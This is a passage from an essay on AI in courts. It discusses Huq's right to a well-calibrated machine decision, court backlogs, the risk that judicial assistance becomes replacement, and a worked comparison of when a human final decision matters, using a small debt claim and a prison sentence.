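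Huq is also sceptical about using an individual right to limit the power that machine learning gives to states and companies, because people who face them alone are easy to pressure. He would prefer to break up the concentration of power directly. Individual objections can even make a system less accurate. In an essay for Psyche, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. If the human reviewers give in, the total number of wrong grades rises.

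Huq therefore suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet industry standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning of calibration, in which a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 people with a score of 20% go on to reoffend. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) describes his position as a right to better decisions, whether by humans or by machines.

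Huq limits the proposal to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and for which it has enough past data. He includes welfare decisions and the predictions behind bail and sentencing, but excludes many questions that courts now settle at trial, because machine learning could not handle their moral side. Language models have since made that reason weaker. A better reason for the limit is that calibrating a system requires something to compare its answers with. A prediction that someone will reoffend can be checked against what they later do, but there is no similar check for a discretionary sentence.

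### The cost of delay

The time that human decisions take harms people who are waiting for a judgment. Suppose a court receives 11,000 claims a year and can decide 10,000. After five years it has a backlog of 5,000 claims, and a new claimant waits six months for the court to start on the case. A small business that is owed money may fail during that wait. A defendant who spends ten months in custody before receiving a six-month sentence has been held four months too long. A system that decided these cases in a day would prevent such injustice, even if it were no more accurate than a judge.

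However, the final decision may not cause most of the delay. Suppose a contested claim takes a judge five hours, and AI help with the file, the research and the draft reduces this to one. The same judges can then decide five times as many claims. At 10,000 claims a year, the remaining hour per claim would occupy about seven judges, if each has 1,500 hours a year for cases. Removing the human decision would save about seven salaries, which a state could choose to pay to keep that decision.

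Delay is therefore a better argument for using AI to help judges than for using it to replace them. Delay also explains why help can turn into replacement. Ehrlich thinks that overburdened courts will probably find the technology irresistible, and a court that has cut the time spent on a task from five hours to one will be tempted to cut it further, even to a minute.

### Whether assistance can stay assistance

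Most courts try to get the benefits of both sides by letting AI assist while the judge decides. Some critics consider this compromise unstable. Their objection has three parts:

- People who watch a system that is usually right stop paying attention, and they lose the skills they would need to notice a mistake.
- A judge's presence creates a false sense of security, as Green also argues, so a court may accept a program that it would never trust to decide alone.
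- The result is delegation without a law that permits it. If parliament openly gave a task to a machine, it would at least have to debate the risks and set safeguards.

The critics propose giving machines whole tasks that do not need a judge, such as transcribing hearings, sorting files and removing names from published judgments, and leaving the rest to judges. Where the contributions of judge and machine are too mixed to separate, as when a judge edits an AI draft, the critics say the state should decide openly whether the judge or the machine does the task, and may have to ban AI from it.

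The objection is strongest on its second and third points, which remain true however good the AI is. The first is less certain because judges have often ignored risk scores, although a complete draft is harder to ignore than a score. Bennett Moses also expects judges to lose some of their skill even if they edit the drafts.

Green's proposal for institutional oversight would at least force a court to produce evidence that its judges catch mistakes. But a court with a large backlog has a strong motive to justify a tool it badly wants.

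It is hard to divide tasks cleanly between humans and AI because the steps of a decision affect one another. Whoever chooses what goes into the summary of a file influences the outcome, so a strict division would leave all summaries of disputed evidence to humans, which would take them a lot of time. The boundaries also move when suppliers add functions to a tool that a court already uses.

It may be more realistic to divide the work by time, with the judge recording a provisional decision before a program checks it. Others can then see what the program changed. This takes longer than editing a draft, so it suits cases where the judge's own choice matters most.

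Courts can also divide the work by case. A program could decide claims of a certain type, and a judge could decide any that turn out to be unusual. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of claim.

### A system that errs less than any judge

Suppose years of careful trials show that an AI system makes mistakes in 1% of cases, while even the best judge makes them in 4%.

The five arguments apply very differently to the following two cases. In the first, a plumber claims €900 for a repair. The customer has already paid €300 and admits owing the rest, so the law allows only one award, €600. In the second, a woman with two small children to look after has pleaded guilty to a burglary, her first offence. The law allows any sentence between one and four years in prison. The AI system recommends 26 months, and a judge who has read the file would choose 18.

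| Argument | The €600 debt | The prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Parliament can give the decision to a program and say which authority answers for it | Parliament may have to amend the constitution first |
| Answerability | The authority can correct the sum and pay interest | Nobody can give back eight months, and someone should account for them |
| Reasons | Anyone can check the subtraction | The same facts can support both 18 and 26 months |
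| Shared exposure | Adds little | Matters most, because there is room for mercy |
| Independence | An audit of invoices and payments would reveal a bias towards creditors | A bias can stay hidden within the lawful range |

In the debt claim, there is little case for a human final decision once a statute authorises the system. Cost is another argument against one, because if a judge's time costs €150 an hour, two hours would use up half the sum in dispute. An accurate decision today is worth more to the plumber than a judge's attention in six months, and the customer loses nothing she was entitled to keep.

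The answer changes if the customer says that the repair flooded her kitchen or that someone forged her signature. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three considerations for deciding when not to simply apply a general rule to a person: how far the rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain the result is, and how much harm it could do. A claim of forgery makes the result much less certain, so she should be able to reach a judge. Manchanda and colleagues also insist that people need a human to turn to when the data about them is wrong or their circumstances are unusual.

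It is unclear whether the system's lower error rate in the burglary case means that it miscalculates less often, overlooks fewer documents or predicts reoffending better. None of these would show that 26 months is right and 18 wrong, because both sentences are lawful. Two hours is also a short time for a judge to spend on a choice that concerns eight months of someone's life.

A supporter of the system can still raise the serious objection that keeping the decision human would lead to more faulty sentences. In 10,000 criminal cases, the best judge would make 400 mistakes and the system 100, so at least 300 more people would receive a faulty sentence. They might reasonably ask why they should suffer for the sake of shared exposure or a judge's responsibility.

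The state can avoid much of this harm without giving up the human decision. The judge would sentence first, and the system would then look for mistakes. If it flagged 300 of the 400 mistakes, and a second judge accepted 240 of those warnings and no false ones, 160 mistakes would remain. Keeping the human decision would then result in 60 extra faulty sentences instead of 300.

Some of the remaining 60 are probably mistakes that take no discretion to correct, such as a failure to deduct time spent in custody. For these, the law could make the system's correction take effect unless a judge gives a reason to reject it. Others will be harder to correct, such as an overlooked medical report, because a judge has to decide whether it should change the sentence. Leaving that decision to a judge means accepting that the judge will sometimes get it wrong when the system would not have.
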